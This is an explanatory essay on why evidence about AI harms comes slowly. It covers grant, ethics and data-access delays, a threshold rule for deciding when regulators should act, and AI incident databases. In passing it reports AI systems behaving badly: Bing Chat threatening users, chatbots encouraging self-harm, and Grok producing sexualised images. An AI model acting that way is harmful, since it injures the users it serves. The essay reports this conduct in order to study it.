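# Producing fast and reliable evidence on AI harms

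## Why evidence on AI harms arrives late

Researchers who study AI harms try to establish whether and how AI systems are damaging people, and how often. An AI harm is damage to people, property, rights or institutions that an AI system caused or contributed to. An AI incident is a single event in which such harm occurs, for example when a user follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine, or when police arrest the wrong man because of a face-recognition system. Regulators, courts, schools and AI developers rely on this research when they decide what to allow, change or withdraw.

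Research findings on AI harms tend to come late. A university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier has to win a grant, get ethics approval, obtain data from the company, collect her own data, analyse it all and get the paper through peer review. Meanwhile, the developer keeps changing the product "on a daily or weekly basis", according to J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, quoted in a University of Cambridge summary of his work.

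Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the median publication, the newest model tested was 474 days old. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor's release. In medicine, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the average gap between a model's release and the study of it grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in mid-2026. Most of these papers concern how well models perform, and few concern harm. Harm studies also need affected users, so their lag is probably no shorter.

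### The stages of a study

Evidence on AI harms is delayed first by the wait for funding. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) aims to tell applicants within six months whether it will fund them. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes an official at one university who says its proposals now spend an average of 207 days in review, and its successful proposals wait 395 days. That university may not be typical, but NSF is also making fewer grants. By 5 July 2026, its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, a natural funder for work on AI harms, had made 38 awards in the fiscal year, compared with an average of 357 by the same point in fiscal years 2021 to 2024.

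A study that involves people usually also needs ethics approval. At UT Southwestern, a medical university in Texas, the monthly median time from submission to approval between December 2023 and December 2024 ranged from 24 to 51 days for studies on the expedited track and from 38 to 85 days for studies that went to the full committee. Dutch medical committees took a median of 98 days to approve regular research in 2019, according to *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands*. For COVID-19 research in 2020, the median was 10.5 days, based on only 28 studies. The committees' own share of the time fell from 50 days to 8. The size of the drop suggests that protocols usually spend much of the delay waiting for review, since reviewers presumably moved COVID-19 protocols to the front of the queue rather than reading them six times faster.

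Then the researcher needs data, and the company usually holds the most useful part. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on large online services, lets approved researchers request it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), they can ask for records of what individual users saw, or for the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of a feature by giving them to different users. Tech Policy Press explains that a national regulator has 80 working days, or about sixteen weeks, to check the application and draw up a formal request to the company. The company may then ask for changes, and a disagreement can go to mediation. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*.

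ChatGPT came under these duties only this year, when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot in the law's strictest tier, and OpenAI had until the end of November 2026 to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). A researcher who applied on 1 December could therefore wait until late March 2027 before her request reached OpenAI. The data she could request might also not include what she wants to study. The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), and the 159.1 million people who use that function are only some of ChatGPT's users. Long personal conversations that never involve a web search may well not be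 covered.

The time needed to collect data depends on the study's design. In a randomised study, researchers assign people by chance to use a product or not, or to use different versions of it. The groups then differ only by luck at the start, so a later difference probably comes from the product. In an observational study, researchers compare people who choose to use the product with those who use it less or not at all. Randomised experiments on social media have often lasted a week or a month, according to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, a survey by Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025). In a Nature column, *The fight to keep big tech in check*, the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben wrote that it takes years to follow people for long enough to show that a technology harmed their mental health.

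Analysis and writing come next, followed by peer review, in which independent experts assess the study, usually at the request of a journal or conference. Gabashvili found submission dates for 545 journal articles. The median article was submitted 299 days after the release of the newest model it studied and was published 137 days later. Authors who do not want to wait can post a preprint, a paper made public before peer review.

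| Stage | Typical duration | Source | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant decision | 6 months (target) to 13 months (successful proposals at one university) | NSF; Agarwal | Waiting |
| Ethics approval | 24–51 days expedited; 38–85 days full committee; 98 days for regular Dutch medical research | UT Southwestern; *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* | Waiting, apart from the reading itself |
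| Access to company data | Up to 16 weeks before the company receives the request, then open-ended | Tech Policy Press | Waiting |
| Data collection | A week to several years | Bak-Coleman and colleagues; Nature | Gathering |
| Analysis and writing | No separate figure; part of the 299 days before submission | Gabashvili | Work on the data |
| Journal review and publication | 137 days | Gabashvili | Waiting, apart from review and revision |

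The waiting stages before data collection add up to about 460 days at the shorter figures (six months, 32 days for expedited ethics review, sixteen weeks, 137 days) and just over two years at the longer ones. Few studies go through every stage one after another, and a team that already has money and needs nothing from a company skips two of them, so these totals describe a bad case rather than an average one.

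An expert who reads a protocol may protect the participants or catch a mistake, but nothing is gained while the protocol waits to be read, so that wait can be cut without making the study less reliable. Cutting the time spent gathering data, however, loses information. If a harm takes six months to develop, a four-week study will miss it, however large the grant. Funders and researchers already have three ways to shorten or rearrange the waits: rapid-response grants, which funders award in days or weeks; preprints; and registered reports, which are papers whose question and method a journal reviews and accepts before the results exist.

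Faster peer review alone would remove only part of the lag. Among the articles in Gabashvili's sample that were published after a successor model came out, 80.6% were already a model behind when the journal received them. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute much of the lag to the choice of model. In their sample, the median randomised trial tested a model 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint, and 62% of the trials tested a model family whose developer had stopped issuing releases. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs. However, that comparison rests on 22 trials, and the effect of model choice is hard to separate from that of study duration, because a team that began testing GPT-3.5 when it was current and published three years later also counts as having tested a discontinued family. Still, a trial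 team that can switch to the newest model when recruitment starts can shorten the lag by some months.

### A cycle of missing evidence

The queues are long partly because companies leave safety research to outside scientists. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025), an article in the journal Science, starts from the inquest into the death of the London teenager Molly Russell. The coroner named online content as a contributing cause while scientists were still debating whether such harm occurs. The article describes a cycle in which companies release products to millions of people and spend too little on testing their safety, leaving the job to scientists in universities and charities. Those scientists have a fraction of the money and little access to the companies' data, so they cannot produce strong causal evidence (evidence that the product caused the harm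 and did not merely accompany it) in the time available. Without that evidence, governments find it hard to regulate. Companies that escape regulation have little reason to pay for safety research, and the cycle repeats with the next product.

Orben and Matias argue that technology companies point to the slow pace of science and the lack of hard evidence when they resist regulation. Matias alleges that some executives refused to put substantial resources into safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also declined to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) lists precedents in other industries, such as tobacco and asbestos companies that concealed research on their products for decades, and soda makers that paid for distracting accounts of what sugar does to health. Public funders add to the delay because, in Orben's experience, they award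 grants only once concern about a technology has passed a critical point, when politicians already want answers.

The weakest step in the loop is from missing evidence to missing regulation, because governments can regulate by size. The European Union placed ChatGPT under duties of risk assessment, independent audit and data access because of how many people use its search function, without waiting for proof that it harms them. Such a rule may also produce the missing data. But a government that wants to restrict a particular feature, or ban a product for children, will have to say what harm the measure prevents, and Orben and Matias's argument holds up better in those cases. They propose, among other remedies, public registries of harms and a standard they call minimum viable evidence, which would let the testing of remedies begin on less proof.

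Other researchers on digital harms blame persistently weak methods in their own field. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, argue that these methods led to a misunderstanding of social media's harms, and that research on AI and young people will make the same mistakes unless scientists fix the methods first. They recommend measured, incremental work. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a scientist without company data will often fall back on a weak method, but they have different implications for speed. More money and shorter queues would help with the first problem, though they could also produce poor studies sooner if methods stay weak.

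### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which assesses the most capable AI systems and their risks, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or that cause harm, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

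Orben and Matias attribute much of the delay in evidence to decisions about funding and access, whereas the dilemma as stated takes the delay as given. Bengio and colleagues lend their view some support by noting that developers have incentives to withhold important information. If regulators could get a company's test results in two weeks, they would still have to choose between acting early and waiting, but waiting would be much less harmful. A government can also decide how much proof it needs before it acts, regardless of how fast the proof arrives.

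### How a fast study goes wrong

A quick study is useful only if its result is right, and it can be wrong in several ways that require different safeguards.

The simplest reason a rushed study can mislead is chance. Statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, depends heavily on the number of participants. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of users who have some bad outcome from 2% to 3%. By the standard formula, a randomised study needs about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A hurried team that recruits 500 per group has a chance of about 17%. It will probably report no effect, which is falsely reassuring. If it does find a statistically significant rise, its estimate will be nearly double the true rise or more, because a smaller difference would not be significant in a study of that size.

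Bias is a systematic error, and recruiting more people does not remove it. If lonely people are drawn to chatbots, an observational study will find heavy users lonelier than light users even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Randomising deals with that problem but leaves others, including the bias that comes from running a trial too briefly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short trials with a two-week study of long-term smokers who quit cigarettes. The quitters become irritable and gain weight, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that smoking is good for people's mood and weight. Experts who review a body of studies rate each one's risk of bias, meaning how far its design could have distorted its result. They work through set questions, such as whether the groups were really assigned by chance and how many participants dropped out.

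A large, fair study can also measure the wrong thing. Orben's team often has to ask people how long they spend online because companies restrict access to their records, and hours of use don't show whether a person saw harmful content. AI researchers are similarly tempted to test a model on prepared questions, which takes days, instead of observing what happens to its users. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its risk in the real world.

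A sound design on paper does not protect a study against fraud, the deliberate invention or alteration of data. Detecting fraud requires checking the underlying records, which hurried reviewers seldom have time to do. When a company holds the records, outsiders may be unable to check them.

The longer a study takes to appear, the more likely it is to describe a product that no longer exists, even though its findings may be correct for that product. Readers often cannot tell when this has happened. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of those available in full gave the date of the test, and the paper estimates that just over half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. Half of the medical trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted did not specify which model version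 they had used.

Gabashvili notes that a new version does not invalidate an old finding. An outdated model that millions still use can matter more than the latest one. How long a finding stays relevant depends partly on what the researchers studied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues urge their field to study specific design choices instead of the overall effect of social media, and the same advice suits AI. A result about one release of a chatbot may be out of date within months, but a result about what happens when a chatbot remembers what a user confided earlier could apply to every later product that does the same.

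## Deciding how much certainty a decision needs

How sure a regulator needs to be that an AI product is harmful depends on the consequences of being wrong. Doctors make the same judgement about patients, and *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat someone for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, because chemotherapy is so toxic.

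### The threshold rule

According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in a 1975 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. Their rule applies to AI harms with little change.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to make a company withdraw a chatbot feature. If she acts and the feature turns out to be harmless, the false alarm costs A: users lose something useful and the company loses money. If she does nothing and the harm is real, people suffer damage H. Call her probability that the harm is real p. Acting then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × A, and doing nothing has an expected loss of p × H. Acting is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

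p > A / (A + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should act once the harm is more likely than not. If ignoring a real harm is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, she should act once the harm's probability reaches 5%. She has to express A and H in the same unit, but only their ratio matters.

The regulator should include in H only the damage that her action would prevent. She also has to avoid counting the rarity of a harm twice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of double counting in medicine. If the feature harms one user in a thousand, H already reflects that rarity, so p must be the probability that the feature causes such harm at all. If she uses one in a thousand for p as well, she will almost never act.

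The usual test of statistical significance instead limits how often a study reports an effect when there is none. The limit is conventionally 5%, whether the suspected harm is a minor annoyance or a suicide. A regulator who waits for a significant result has therefore adopted a standard of evidence without considering A or H.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A false alarm causes a loss of 20. The harm, if real, causes a loss of 100, spread evenly over the next 12 months. A regulator thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the harm is real. Her threshold for acting is 20/120, or 0.167, so on present evidence she should act. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14, compared with 0.3 × 100 = 30 for doing nothing.

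She could also wait for a study. Each month of waiting adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 100/12 = 2.5. A study that always gives the right answer removes all later losses, so it is worth waiting for if it takes less than 14/2.5 = 5.6 months.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose the study detects 80% of real harms and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no harm. Over the full year, missed harms would add 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 to the total, and false alarms would add 0.7 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.7. Each month of waiting now adds 2 instead of 2.5, because the study would have missed 0.5 of the monthly harm anyway. The total for a study lasting t months is 6.7 + 2t, which is below 14 only if the study takes less than about 3.7 months.

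The regulator's estimate of 0.3 is only a guess, and how long she can wait for a study depends heavily on it. She could wait 9.6 months for a perfect study if the probability is 0.2, but only 1.6 months if it is 0.6. The choice between acting and doing nothing is less sensitive to the estimate, since acting is better at any probability above 0.167. Two experts who put the probability at 0.2 and 0.6 can therefore agree that acting is better than doing nothing and still disagree about whether to run a study first.

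The regulator can use the same numbers to check, before anyone pays for a study, whether its result could change her decision. The hurried team described earlier, with 500 people per group, had a 17% chance of detecting a real rise in harm. If that team found no effect, her probability would fall only from 0.3 to 0.27. That is still well above her threshold, so she should act whatever the study finds and has no reason to wait for it. If the study with 80% power found no effect, her probability would fall to 0.08, which is low enough to leave the feature alone.

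### Acting while the study runs

Besides withdrawing the feature or leaving it untouched until the results come in, the regulator may be able to order a reversible measure for the length of the study, such as switching the feature off by default. Suppose this measure causes a loss of 0.5 a month whether or not the harm is real, and prevents half of the harm. The loss from waiting for a perfect study then falls from 2.5 to 1.75 a month, so she can wait up to eight months. For the study with 80% power, the limit rises from about 3.7 months to about 5.8.

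| Course of action | Expected loss if results take 3 months | Expected loss if results take 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect study, no interim measure | 7.5 | 15 |
| Study with 80% power, no interim measure | 12.7 | 18.7 |
| Perfect study, interim measure | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Study with 80% power, interim measure | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Withdraw the feature now, no study | 14 | 14 |

A perfect six-month study is worth waiting for only if the interim measure is in place. Even then, a realistic study is not quite worth the wait.

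In some cases the full remedy is reversible too. The 20 in the example is a one-off loss, as when a company dismantles a feature and permanently loses its customers. If the loss instead built up each month and stopped when the regulator lifted her order, she should withdraw the feature immediately and study it while it is withdrawn. Doing this for six months would have an expected loss of 7 with a perfect study, compared with 15 for waiting.

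Health economists distinguish between approving a treatment while research continues and allowing it only in research. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* recommends allowing it only in research when a decision would be hard to reverse or would make further data harder to collect. The second condition matters for AI harms because a total ban on a feature leaves no users to study. A regulator who wants to learn whether a ban is right has to keep the feature running for some people, for example in a trial.

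In more detailed models, the same reasoning sometimes favours the quick study and sometimes the slow one. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022), written partly by scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, compares two tests of a hypothetical chemical that might cause fatal illness. One cost $5,000, took a year and estimated the chemical's toxicity to within a factor of 10,000. The other cost $5 million, took five years and estimated it to within a factor of 100. With no delay, the precise test would have been worth more to a regulator who acts only when confident that the risk exceeds a fixed limit ($36.7 billion compared with $31.4 billion). Once the illness that would occur during testing was counted, the rough test was worth more, at $28.9 billion compared with $23.1 billion. The precise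 test was worth more when the regulator started with a better idea of the toxicity, because the rough one then added too little. Waiting is also better in a drug-approval example in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, where two more years of research save about 435 years of good health and the delay loses about 127.

*Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (Dijk, Krijkamp and colleagues, 2024) tested decision rules on real evidence about antibody drugs for patients in hospital with COVID-19, comparing each rule's choices with the best choices in hindsight. A rule based only on the direction and statistical significance of the pooled trial results did worst. The US drug regulator's actual decisions lost up to $16 billion, and a rule that weighed the value of another trial against the cost of delay lost up to $2 billion. The comparison somewhat favors that last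 rule, because the hindsight benchmark used the same method with better information. Still, the result fits the reasoning above that statistical significance alone is not enough to decide what a regulator should do.

### Minimum viable evidence and the "bad if true" list

Orben and Matias's minimum viable evidence applies a low threshold to testing remedies. In the University of Cambridge summary of their article, Orben complains that designers and scientists often need causal evidence of harm before anyone lets them test a fix. She and Matias want research on harms and research on remedies to run in parallel. The threshold rule supports this, because testing a remedy wastes little if the harm turns out not to exist. If the loss from a false alarm is 2 instead of 20, the threshold in the example falls from 0.167 to about 0.02. A trial of a remedy can also help to establish the harm. If people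 whose chatbot stops remembering what they confide become less distressed than people whose chatbot still remembers, the memory feature was probably part of the problem. The same evidence would not justify a ban, because a mistaken ban does far more damage than a mistaken trial.

Under their proposal, the amount of evidence needed would fall further if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and was not open about its own safety tests. One reason for this is that delay makes waiting a worse choice. If a dispute over data stretches a perfect four-month study to eight months, the expected loss from waiting in the example rises from 10 to 20, and acting now becomes the better choice. Lowering the threshold would also make secrecy less profitable. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that a company has a lot of room to evade the rules when it keeps the details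 of its system private and the regulator has to prove a violation. But lowering the threshold as a penalty can lead to action against a product that is probably safe. A regulator could avoid that by fining the company for obstruction and still setting the threshold by the expected losses from acting and from waiting.

Matias and Orben have also proposed a "bad if true" list, described in *Bad If True* from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. People would report severe incidents to a central registry, and the possible harms would go on the list before anyone had confirmed them. A design would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in and estimates of the possible damage changed. Scientists could use the list to choose what to study and to justify the choice to funders, and companies could start on safer designs before a regulator required them. The proposal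 is modelled on a priority list for chemicals, an approach that both Greenpeace and the chemicals industry have promoted.

Adding a harm to an early-warning list requires very little evidence if the only consequence is that researchers look into it. But journalists and parents would probably read a listing as an accusation, and a company could lose customers over an unfounded report. The more people treat a listing as proof of harm, the more evidence it should require, which would make the list less useful as an early warning.

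### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, objected that it addressed harms nobody had observed. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect these and similar statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and argue that holding regulation to this standard makes evidence harder to get.

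They give a historical reason to be suspicious of calls to wait for more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made similar arguments. They also argue that the existing evidence on AI is skewed, partly because companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. In addition, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data.

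Missing evidence is therefore weak grounds for reassurance, but it does not show that any particular harm is likely, and a regulator who acted on every unmeasured possibility would respond to many false alarms. Casper and colleagues address this by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which imposes little burden and produces the missing evidence.

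The threshold rule leads to the same distinction, because a process rule has a small A. But A may not be small for all fifteen measures that Casper and colleagues propose. Registering a model is paperwork, while a thorough risk assessment by outside experts takes staff and time. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome of these measures, but that reply applies less well to smaller firms. When they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US in February 2025, none fully required independent risk assessments, and only the EU required reports on monitoring after release.

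One of their targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, which argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. The two sides agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. The 2024 article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, acknowledges that evidence and consensus often come slowly and wants researchers to pursue both aggressively. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether governments should force companies to produce the evidence, and how much governments may restrict before the evidence exists.

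### The case for waiting

It is easy to underestimate the harm a premature rule can do. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) warn in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* that policies built on overstated evidence can fail, cause harm and damage public trust in science. As an example, they analysed reports on social media and teenagers by three American bodies, published within about eighteen months of one another, and found that fewer than 1% of the sources appeared in all three. The US Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access further, while the National Academies cautioned against measures aimed at the whole population.

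The Surgeon General's office found too little evidence to call the platforms sufficiently safe, and the National Academies found that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Both findings can be true. The two bodies disagreed about what to do in the meantime, which depends on A and H as well as on p. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health* recounts that the former Surgeon General called for companies to prove their platforms safe. Requiring proof of safety sets a very low threshold for action, which is hard to defend for a product that helps many people unless the possible harm is grave.

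A second argument for waiting concerns what AI adds to existing risks. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He is right that H should include only the harm AI adds. Suppose that 60 of the 100 units of damage in the example would have happened anyway, because people would have found the same bad advice through a search engine. Then H is 40, the threshold rises to 0.33, and the regulator with a probability of 0.3 should leave the feature alone.

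Requiring a firm estimate of marginal risk before taking any action goes too far, because it asks for near certainty whatever the stakes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) builds risk models that separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would occur without it. For biological weapons, the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate. A government that waited for a firm estimate would therefore wait longest in an area where a mistake could be among the most harmful.

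### Who sets the threshold

Orben and Matias suggest panels of affected people or members of the public, or "science courts", in which groups of experts make rapid assessments. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that, where possible, assessors set the standard before testing, drawing on experts and on what affected communities know about the consequences. Assessors would have to justify the standard by how severe an error could be, who would suffer from it, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives were.

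Experts are best placed to estimate p in the threshold rule, but the relative weight of A and H is a question of values, and a parent or a disabled user of the product has as much standing to answer it as a statistician. If the experts set all three, their own values will affect the result without being stated.

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to organise expert consensus on AI policy, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC authors work towards agreement through repeated discussion and describe remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, which is roughly what a regulator needs for p. But the IPCC has produced only six assessments in 37 years, a pace far too slow for decisions about a chatbot feature. Bommasani also concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money. A small standing panel with published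 conflicts of interest would probably work better for single decisions.

Interested parties can manipulate every term in the rule. A company can exaggerate the cost of compliance, which raises A, or pay for studies that cast doubt on the harm, which lowers p. It can flood a consultation with technical material, a form of influence that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) calls information capture. It can also release a new version and insist that the old evidence no longer counts. Campaigners can exaggerate H, and if they make it large enough, almost any probability will exceed the threshold. A rival firm could organise complaints to push a competitor's product up a "bad if true" list. Under minimum viable evidence, a company could avoid being labelled obstructive by handing over a mass of useless data, or be labelled unfairly for refusing a request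 that would breach its users' privacy.

Publishing A, H and the threshold before the results arrive blocks the simplest of these moves, changing the standard once the findings are inconvenient. The regulator still needs a way to revise them when the product or its use changes. It could allow revisions only on a fixed date, or only before anyone has seen the data, and could require the panel to publish its reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that when a law uses a threshold to determine which companies it covers, lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

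## Recording and investigating individual AI incidents

A regulator's first estimate of the probability that a product causes a particular harm usually comes from individual cases, such as a parent's complaint, a news story or a family's lawsuit. Before a case can serve as evidence, someone has to check that the event happened, that an AI system played a part in it, and that nobody has already recorded it under another name. Several public databases do some of this checking.

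### The main databases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Most are news articles, and human editors review them.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the rules for adding an incident to the database. An editor has to identify a specific event, an AI system, and either harm or a near miss in which something outside the system prevented harm. The editor also applies a "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A legal citation invented by a chatbot qualifies once a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if a colleague catches it in a draft. Test failures, service outages and wrong answers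 that nobody relied on normally don't qualify.

The database separates reports from incidents. When a second newspaper covers an event, or the victim's family sues a year later, the editors attach the new document to the existing incident. Campaigns are an exception, since a large fraud operation and one well-documented theft within it may each get a record. The number of incidents is therefore not exactly the number of separate events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, and the total has since reached about 1,600.

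The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor that relies on software. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first groups the day's articles into events. A small language model then discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model checks whether any of them belong with the new event.

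The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to enter as a separate event. This is a serious weakness for harms that end up in court, because lawsuits generate news for years. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, which came down to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

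On 5 December 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,935 on 10 November, or about 29 new entries a day. In the spring, more than a third of the 14,530 entries were hazards, so the total would not be a count of harmful events even if there were no duplicates.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify records from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity. The tracker collects no incidents of its own, so adding its 1,600 incidents to the database's total would count them twice.

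AIAAIC, an independent repository, began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It accepts public submissions and reviews them against its own criteria. It also includes controversies, even those in which the main complaint is that a company was secretive about its system (AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*), so its total would not be comparable with those of the other repositories.

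### Agreement between classifiers

Two people who read the same incident reports often disagree about how bad the harm was. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, each on ten kinds of harm. Agreement between raters is usually measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than expected by chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31 for severity, which is conventionally called "fair", and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act.

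The same pilot compared eight language models with the consensus the two reviewers reached after discussion. Several models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, but that level was low (0.31). On the EU risk level, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, the best model reached the human level on every scheme, but the team had tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents and has not yet tested them on new ones. Earlier spot checks by the tool's developer, reported in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), suggested that the tool's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents.

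Agreement is much higher on narrow factual questions. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify which work tasks an AI system had been involved in. Two researchers who checked its answers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89. The model's agreement with their consensus was 0.76 at first and rose to 0.97 after the researchers refined the prompt, but this was measured on the same 100 incidents. The researchers were also judging answers the model had already given, which probably made agreement easier than if they had identified the tasks themselves.

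Better instructions will not remove all the disagreement, because news reports often leave out what a reader needs to judge cause and severity. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues conclude in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. The databases are safer to use for finding cases of a certain type than for comparing average severity from year to year.

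### Why news counts give neither a rate nor a trend

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of people who used a product or the number of miles a car drove, and the databases don't have one. The number of reported incidents can rise because a product has become more dangerous, more people use it, or journalists have become more interested, and a reader can't tell which from the count alone.

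Journalists also cover some AI harms more than others. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral will almost certainly enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. People there may never connect the refusals with the model, and so would have nothing to report. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, adds that some harms rarely happen as separate events, such as students learning less because they rely on AI. Reports can also take months to reach a database, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out, so the latest months may look safer than they were.

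Self-driving cars allow a direct check on news-based incident counts, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly counts from 2019 to early 2025 and found a correlation of 0.12. When they used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two series put 15% of months in the same phase, compared with about 10% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06). Part of the mismatch is probably because the database's series seems to have included Tesla crashes and some cases from outside California, which the state's reports would not cover. Even so, somebody with only the news-based series would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were rising.

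Incident counts are also hard to interpret because records cover very different numbers of cases. One record in the OECD monitor covers about three million sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok, while another may cover a single faulty court filing. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count the self-harm cases in the AI Incident Database, and found two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries about large numbers of conversations or chatbots. Their separate estimate, based mainly on OpenAI's figures, suggests that the share of conversations about self-harm that chatbots handled badly fell from about 60% to about a third over the same period. This estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, but it shows that a count can rise sharply while the rate falls.

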